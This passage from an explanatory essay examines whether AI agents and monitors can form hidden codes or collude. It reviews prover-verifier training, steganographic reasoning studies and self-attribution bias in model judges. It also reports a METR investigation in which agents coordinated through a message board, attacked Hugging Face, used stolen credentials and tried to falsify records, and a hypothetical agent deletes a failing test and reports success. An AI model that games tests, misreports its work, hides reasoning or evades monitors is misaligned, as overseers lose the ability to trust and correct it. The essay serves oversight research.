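The closest they came was an analysis of why some of their training went wrong. They trained a very small model, a discriminator, to tell the helpful prover's solutions from the sneaky prover's. They measured how often it ranked a random helpful solution above a random sneaky one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. By the end of the first round, its score was close to 1. The two provers had developed different styles, and since one was mostly right and the other mostly wrong, a verifier trained on their solutions could learn to recognise the style instead of the errors. The styles would then act as a kind of code, although neither prover had adopted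 its style to signal anything.

In the last round, the discriminator stayed close to 0.5 throughout, as expected from the marked-answer example once the sneaky prover has copied every mark that was easy to imitate. This is good evidence against a simple code, such as one in word choice or layout, but it doesn't rule out a subtler code that a very small model would miss but the verifier could use.

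Training removes a shared code only if the sneaky prover is trying to pass as the helpful one. Under another reward, any solution that failed its prover's role got a fixed penalty, and only the others earned their verifier score. The sneaky prover quickly learned to give wrong solutions but was slow to make them convincing. The two provers' styles remained easy to tell apart in every round, and the verifier did not steadily become harder to fool. The helpful prover's marks survived even though the sneaky prover had the same weights and was present throughout, because copying them was not its first priority. The marks would also survive if a sneaky prover could forge them but held back in training.

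The adversary may not be the only cause of the better result. The models never updated together within a phase, and they returned to their original weights after every round, so a code could survive from one round to the next only through the verifier's training data. Rita and colleagues got more regular messages just by restarting the listener. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a scheme without assigned roles. The prover trained only for the verifier's score until the prover's accuracy collapsed, and its mistakes were added to the next verifier's training data. This made the verifier somewhat more robust, but people judged the solutions no better from one round to the next. That suggests the sneaky role matters, though the human result comes from the same flawed pilot.

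### Solving first, explaining afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding the legibility tax by letting one model solve the problem in its own way and training a second to make the solution readable. Kim and Lee built such a system. They trained a solver only for correct answers and then froze it. A translator rewrites the solver's solution so that a verifier can check it. A sneaky translator writes convincing solutions with wrong answers, and it receives the true answer so that it knows which one to avoid.

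The original definition of completeness requires the helpful prover to always be right, but a model can present its correct solutions clearly and still get other problems wrong. Kim and Lee also change this definition, requiring only that the verifier accept the translator's solution whenever the solver's answer was correct. Their theorem is otherwise like Kirchner and colleagues', but it also shows that in equilibrium the translator always keeps the solver's answer.

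Kim and Lee used much smaller models, Llama-2-7b for the solver and translators and Qwen2-1.5B for the verifier. The solver answered 57.0% of 1,024 test problems correctly and the translator 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a prover trained in the ordinary game. The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of cases. The tax had almost disappeared, although Kim and Lee note that the ordinary prover had no room to reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of its poor result.

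The results don't show that the translations are legible to people. There was no human study, and the training ran for only two rounds. The sneaky translator took longer to fool the verifier in the second round, and the faithful translator's solutions generally became shorter and better structured.

Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it ends in the solver's answer. A translation can be faithful in this sense without reflecting how the solver reached that answer, and the translator isn't rewarded for reflecting it. If the solver guessed, or used a method that happens to work on this kind of problem, the translator still earns its reward by writing a sound derivation of the same number.

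The ordinary game doesn't guarantee that kind of faithfulness either. Kirchner and colleagues say that legibility lets a reader verify a solution while "ignoring how the prover reasoned about it", and that a model's output can be legible without being explained, or the reverse. They argue that correctness matters more when the stakes are high. This is hard to dispute for a word problem, since anyone can check that 5 times 9 is 45 without knowing how the model got there. They also warn that pressure on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, might teach it to hide its intentions. This is a reason to train only the translation and leave the solver's own reasoning alone.

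An explanation of why a classifier called a film review positive, or why a model took some action, has to be checked against the process that led to the label or action. A sneaky prover could be rewarded for arguing for the wrong label, as Morgana is, but it could be rewarded for giving a false reason for the right label only if someone knew the true reason. Researchers sometimes know the true reason because they planted it, as Bazzani and Mossing did with their black square. They could use such cases to score explanations, rewarding a sneaky explainer for convincing the verifier that the square played no part.

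## Which conditions carry over to monitors of deployed AI systems

Suppose a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software, has to make a program pass its tests. It can't fix the last bug, so it deletes the test that exposes the bug and reports that everything passes. A monitor reads the transcript of the agent's reasoning and actions and decides whether to alert a person. Here the agent is the explainer and the monitor is the listener. Steganographic collusion would be a phrase in the transcript that led the monitor not to report the deletion but looked ordinary to a person.

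Private codes arose in the explanation experiments under particular conditions, and oversight shares only some of them.

| Condition | Explainer and listener | Agent and monitor | Effect on the risk in oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | One score for both | Opposed by design, but can overlap | Lower, unless silence pays |
| Training through the verdict | In every update | Only if developers reward the agent for passing | Lower if they keep the verdict out |
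| Learning listener | Learns alongside the explainer | Can stay fixed | Fewer codes, but the agent can exploit fixed weaknesses |
| Common ancestry | Varies | Often the same model or family | Higher |
| Knowledge of the secret | Explainer has the label or can infer it | Agent knows what it did, but not always that it was wrong | Lower for honest mistakes |
| Message capacity | Often a few words | Long transcripts | Higher |
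| Human reader | None during training | Some, mostly of final answers | Less gibberish, but better-hidden codes |
| Intent | None | Possible | Harder to remove |

### When silence pays

When a system misbehaves, its monitor, unlike a listener, should have the opposite incentive. If developers reward the monitor for catching deleted tests, a phrase that made it overlook them would lower its reward, and further training would teach it to ignore the phrase, as a verifier learns to ignore marks.

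Developers can reward a monitor only for what they find out. Suppose they hear about every false alarm, because engineers complain, but discover only one in ten of the misbehaviours that the monitor lets through. The monitor loses one point for each mistake they know of. If an output has probability p of being bad, raising an alarm loses 1 − p points on average and staying silent loses 0.1p. Silence loses fewer points when p is below 10/11, or about 91%, so the monitor does best to pass even an output that is 90% likely to be bad. In most doubtful cases, the agent and the monitor therefore both gain from silence, even though nobody gave them a common reward.

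A monitor with this incentive can pass nearly everything without a signal, so it doesn't need a code. A signal becomes useful when the monitor gains by flagging some outputs and passing others, and the agent knows which are which. That could happen if developers scored the monitor and agent as a team on finished work and also checked some of it themselves.

### Keeping the verdict out of training

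Treviso and Martins' explainer adjusted its word choices to whatever its listener currently understood. An agent adjusts to its monitor in this way only if the monitor's verdict affects the agent's reward. If developers use the verdict only to alert someone or block an action, the agent's weights don't change in response.

When a monitor's verdict affects training, models can learn to change how they write their reasoning. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025) reports three cases in which pressure on a model's chain of thought during reinforcement learning led it to encode its reasoning. The model needed the encoded text to complete its task, and it could apply the encoding to strings it had not seen in training. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) argue in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning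 Is Hard* that the models only learned to avoid the words the monitor checked for, and that the reasoning remained legible rather than hidden inside innocent text. They also cite a 2025 experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues in which training against a monitor taught a model to obscure the reasoning that the monitor penalised. That experiment didn't establish that the model used the obscured text to reason.

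OpenAI tries to avoid this pressure. In an announcement reprinted in CommunityOne's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis*, the company says that it avoids penalising misaligned reasoning during reinforcement learning so that monitors can keep reading it. OpenAI also admits there that some automated graders accidentally scored chains of thought, and that this affected released models. It fixed the affected rewards and found no clear evidence that the reasoning had become harder to monitor. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. Since the accidental grading was limited, the finding is only weak evidence of what deliberate and sustained grading would do.

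OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that reinforcement learning at the current frontier scale does not appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully. Monitorability here means how well a monitor can predict properties of an agent's behaviour that interest the overseer, such as deception. But the result is an average, and monitorability did decline on some tasks that the models could solve with less written reasoning. Also, if a company mostly keeps the chain of thought out of the reward, its training runs mostly lack the condition for a code to develop, so they provide limited evidence about what happens when that condition is present.

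Hiding an agent's reasoning from graders does not protect the rest of the transcript, because a grader still has to score the agent's answers or actions, and training can fit those to whatever the grader scores highly. If the monitor resembles the grader, the agent may learn phrases that both rate favorably.

Developers can unintentionally let a monitor's verdicts influence which agent they deploy. If they train ten versions of an agent and release the one that set off the fewest alarms, they have selected for a low alarm rate, which may reflect better behaviour or just better-sounding transcripts. This selection is much weaker than joint training, because choosing one version out of ten conveys at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, while an explainer gets feedback from its listener on every batch.

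### A monitor that does not change

A monitor that stays fixed while the agent trains can't learn a new meaning for a word such as "script". Milli and colleagues' teacher gave sensible examples when its student was fixed, which suggests that fixing the monitor removes much of the danger of collusion.

The agent can still learn which mistakes the fixed monitor makes, as Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky prover did with its verifier. This isn't collusion, because the verifier gained nothing, but an overseer who relied on its scores would still be misled. The remedy is to retrain the verifier on the solutions that fooled it, with the correct labels.

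Retraining a monitor with wrong labels can encourage collusion. Suppose developers update their monitor every month on the agent's recent transcripts and mark a transcript as acceptable if nobody complained about it. In some of these transcripts, the agent deleted tests and nobody noticed. The monitor then learns to associate the wording the agent tends to use when it deletes tests with acceptable work. If the agent's next round of training rewards it for passing the monitor, the two are being trained together, only slowly.

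### Agreeing without practice

Models that have never trained together need some other way to agree on a code. In the ten-word game, 90 possible codes used one word for each label, so two models that each picked one at random would match once in 90 attempts on average.

Two strangers can agree on a code more often than chance by choosing whatever stands out. Both might use "wonderful" for positive and "dull" for negative, but an outsider would guess the same. Such a code is unlikely to be private unless it relies on something that stands out only to them. Denamganaï notes that every known scheme for making language-model steganography undetectable requires a resource that only the two parties share.

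Work from 2026 supports the view that agreeing on a hidden channel is now harder than building one. Rippin, Marshall and colleagues (2026) report in *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* that capable agents can build hidden channels. Agents without prior contact often settled on the same broad approach but almost never matched on every detail. The study covered only Anthropic's models, and its samples were too small to rule out occasional success.

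The finding is plausible because two agents that must match on eight separate choices, and agree on each 80% of the time, match on all eight only about 17% of the time. If there is one choice on which they never agree, they never match on all eight. Simple codes involve fewer choices, and models that can exchange several messages can correct a mismatch, so matching is hardest when the code is complicated and the models are interacting for the first time.

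Joint training by itself gives the explainer and listener a way to agree on a code. The explanation experiments therefore show how a code develops once a pair can agree on one, but not how often an agent and a separately trained monitor would find one.

### Judging one's own work

If an agent and its monitor derive from the same model, the same things could stand out to both, which could help them form a code. Their shared origin matters even without a code, because a model can judge its own work too leniently.

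*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models as judges of actions such as software patches. In one condition, the model wrote a patch and rated it in the same conversation. In the other, the model rated the same patch after a user presented it in a new conversation. Because the patch was the same, a difference in ratings couldn't come from its quality.

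In new conversations, the ratings scored 0.99 at separating working patches from failing ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The score fell to 0.89 when a model rated its patch in the same reply that contained it, and to 0.92 when it rated the patch in the following reply. The ratings of failing patches had risen more than those of working ones.

Some of the changes were dangerous. In one setting, models were five times more likely to approve a patch that followed a malicious instruction planted in the code. In simulated office email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Some ratings became harsher, but extreme shifts in that direction were five to ten times rarer than extreme shifts towards leniency. Letting the model reason longer before answering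 did not reliably help.

Simply telling a model that it had written the patch hardly changed its ratings. The averages typically stayed within half a point of one another, whoever the prompt named as the author. The effect was also much weaker, and often absent, when another model had written the patch. Khullar and colleagues infer that the judge somehow recognises its own answer.

This leniency resembles collusion because the monitor passes what it should report. But the judge and the author were not trained together to pass one another's work, and the patch need not contain any message. Rewriting a patch without changing what it does would show whether the wording helps to trigger the effect. Khullar and colleagues recommend a simple remedy, which is to move the action to a new context before asking for a rating. They used short, simple tasks, so the size of the effect in long sessions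 is uncertain.

The result also shows a weakness in how developers test monitors. The judge scored 0.99 on patches from another model in either conversational format. A developer who tested the monitor on stored examples would therefore expect 0.99, but the monitor would score about 0.9 on work it had just produced itself.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Models can also come to share dispositions through training data that looks irrelevant. Cloud and colleagues trained a student model on a teacher model's outputs, such as sequences of numbers, and the student picked up an unrelated trait of the teacher. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) recounts that this worked as long as both came from the same base model. Schrodi and colleagues later traced the transfer to a few positions in the data, where teachers with different traits would have produced different tokens.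 Masking those positions mostly removed the transfer.

The transfer may not require a common base model, so developers may not be able to prevent it by taking the monitor from another family. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), preferences passed between small Pythia models even when the two had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order. Preferences also passed between OLMo models of about a billion parameters that had learned from different collections of text, and a preference for bears passed between Pythia models of different sizes.

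These experiments tested what models learn when trained on another model's outputs. They don't show that a monitor that only reads outputs can decode a hidden signal in them. The results are relevant when developers train a monitor on transcripts from the agent it will check. Even if developers removed every suspicious passage from the transcripts, the monitor might still acquire the agent's dispositions, perhaps including a tolerance for deleted tests. The studies didn't test for that trait, and the models of different origins that showed transfer were far smaller than the systems companies deploy.

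### What the agent and the overseer know

An agent, like an explainer, can signal only what it knows. The coding agent knows that it deleted a test, but it could not have signalled a security flaw that it had introduced unknowingly. A private code could therefore help to hide misbehaviour that the agent recognises, but not its honest errors. Leniency can hide both, because a model may overrate a failing patch that it wrote in good faith.

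The experimenters had the classifier's decision for every review, whereas an overseer needs a monitor because they don't already know which transcripts contain misbehaviour. Developers can plant known cases of misbehaviour and check whether the monitor reports them, but a good result on planted cases may not carry over to the agent's own actions, as the stored patches showed.

### Room for a signal or for a whole calculation

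A monitor's verdict is usually yes or no, so one bit is enough to tell it which answer to give. Even heavily rewritten text can carry that much. Denamganaï reports that paraphrasing limited the encoding schemes built by Roger and Greenblatt to about 3 bits per kilobyte. At that rate, one bit needs roughly 340 characters, or a short paragraph, and an agent's transcript can be thousands of times longer.

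Allowing only messages in a fixed form is more effective. Pandey and colleagues show that, on the incident-reporting task described earlier, such messages carried at most 0.028 bits of information about the private fact, even if the sender and receiver shared a secret key. But a monitor has to see what the agent did, so an overseer can't reduce a transcript to a short form without discarding evidence.

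An agent would need far more room if it had to hide its thinking as well as a signal. Planning a difficult crime in writing, under cover of a text about something else, means that the innocent text has to carry each intermediate step. Schulz and colleagues compared three abilities:

- hiding given information in innocent text,
- reasoning openly in an unreadable format, and
- reasoning inside text that appears to be about another subject.

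The third is called steganographic reasoning. Under reinforcement learning, a model from the Qwen family learned to hide five given values almost perfectly in about a hundred training steps. When it had to calculate the values as it went along, it reached only 69% accuracy after 760 steps, compared with 50% for guessing. It got the first value right and was near chance from the third onwards, which suggests it had worked out the early values internally and then merely written them down.

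Training on worked examples produced steganographic reasoning in some models, but it took 2.4 to 20 times as many training steps as learning to hide a message, and some combinations of model and task never succeeded. The exception was a packing puzzle whose answer leaves many arbitrary choices open. On this puzzle, models learned to hide the whole calculation with every kind of training. With only instructions and examples, GPT-5.5 solved 92% of the hidden problems, compared with 46% without any written working.

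In most of these runs, the researchers supplied the method of hiding, and the training runs mostly rewarded its use. The results therefore measure how easily models learn to hide things once they have a reason and a method. Schulz and colleagues cite earlier experiments as evidence that hidden signals can arise by themselves. In those experiments, models began to hide messages or encode their reasoning during reinforcement learning against a monitor. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) cites several studies of this kind, some with more than one agent. As of September 2026, Schulz and colleagues knew of no production model that had shown steganographic reasoning.

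A phrase that signals a monitor to pass a transcript is easy to hide. Hiding a calculation is harder, which gives overseers some protection against an agent that must write out its reasoning, but almost none against an agent and monitor that need to exchange only one bit.

### Who has to find the text acceptable

Nobody read the messages while Treviso and Martins' explainer and listener were training, so training didn't penalize the explainer for messages that people couldn't follow. Users of a deployed agent do read its final answers, and developers can reward answers that users find clear. This gives users some influence over the agent, but little over the reasoning that a monitor reads.

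Requiring text to satisfy a reader discourages gibberish, but the reader can't penalise a code she doesn't notice. When Schulz and colleagues trained a Qwen model with reinforcement learning, another language model acted as the reader and lowered the reward for text that seemed to contain something out of place. The Qwen model still learned to hide its five values, so pressure for readable text can turn a visible code into one that the reader doesn't notice.

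People are also likely to read only a small part of what agents write, as an investigation in the summer of 2026 showed.

### The message board of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a test of hacking skills called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but many had received impossible tasks, and some of these found a way to leave messages for one another in a software store they all used. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes what followed in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files, and found that around 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, largely to find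 out how the test was scored.

The messages were mostly in English, but they were full of capitals, abbreviations and invented names that METR found hard to interpret without a lot of context. The vast majority of the board's roughly 1.2 million entries were encoded fragments of some 6,000 files, and about 63,000 were ordinary messages. METR could reconstruct who had asked whom for what, so this wasn't steganography. The agents used the encoding to send files over a channel that wasn't made for them, and they discussed their plans in words.

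The board nevertheless developed conventions in Lewis's sense. Agents began their messages with "zz", which put them at the top of the list that other agents saw. The founder of the board may have copied the letters from a name it came across, and once others looked for messages at the top of the list, each newcomer did best to use the same letters. Agents came to use "poisoned" to describe an agent that had already seen its answer by illegitimate means and expected to be disqualified for it. An outsider would not guess that meaning, but could learn it by reading earlier messages. The agents spread these usages within days by writing to one another. They may have had some practice, since OpenAI has said that agents used unsanctioned boards in training from May, and one researcher told METR that they had learned to collaborate in certain cases.

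METR identified no monitor among the participants. About 95% of the agents were copies of one internal OpenAI model and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, and all or nearly all had started with ExploitGym tasks. The agents expected a model to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by the wrong method, and many looked for ways to falsify the record of their actions. OpenAI had not switched on such a check. The agents therefore colluded with one another against a nonexistent monitor, which is a different failure from a monitor colluding with the agents it oversees. METR did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

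The agents were much less interested in disguising their reasoning, even though a reader of the full transcript would have seen it. METR isn't sure why. One possibility it raises is that the agents learned not to worry about a scorer reading their chains of thought, because OpenAI tries to avoid training on them. If so, keeping graders away from the reasoning helped investigators, because agents that were trying to falsify their actions still wrote down what they were doing. METR also considers that the agents may have picked up the idea from a paper about the test.

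The investigation itself was closer to the worry about common ancestry. Most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were long, often many millions of tokens, so METR had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol read them. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. METR found that these AI analysts often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change under an innocent description. The first analyst didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

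METR noticed no outright lies, but it could not rule them out. The episode also does not show that shared weights caused the leniency, because most of the transcripts came from the other model and nobody had a different model read the same transcripts for comparison. That comparison would be simple to run and would show whether investigators need an analyst from another model family.

### A flaw in the objective or a warning about monitors

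The explanation experiments involve no deceit, so one can conclude that they show only a badly written objective. The codes became less useful when researchers improved the objective by adding a penalty or an adversary. An AI system that wanted to deceive its overseers would be a different case, and calling both "collusion" makes a scoring fault sound deliberate.

The same fact can also lead to the opposite conclusion. If a pair can unintentionally defeat the purpose of a setup, an overseer can't assume the setup is safe just because the systems have no hidden aims. Khullar and colleagues argue this for lenient judging, writing that ruling out deliberate scheming isn't enough to rule out failures that resemble collusion. They add that finding such a failure may not be decisive evidence of scheming, which favours the first view.

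A model's limited control over its reasoning is also less reassuring if collusion doesn't require intent. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treats this limit as good for safety, and it should make it harder for a model to deliberately send a coded message in its reasoning. But an explainer never decides to use a code, and training could teach a code to a model that couldn't produce it on request.

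In practice, the two views divide over whether overseers can write a better objective. Researchers could do so for rationale selection because they had the whole text, and for school mathematics because they had the right answers. An overseer often has neither a full account of why an agent acted nor a reliable list of its misdeeds, so "only a flaw in the objective" can describe a flaw that nobody yet knows how to correct. Overseers can, however, keep the monitor's verdict out of the agent's training, an option Treviso and Martins gave up when they trained explainer and listener together. Doing so removes the main reason to expect a private code, and a monitor's leniency towards work like its own becomes the more immediate concern.
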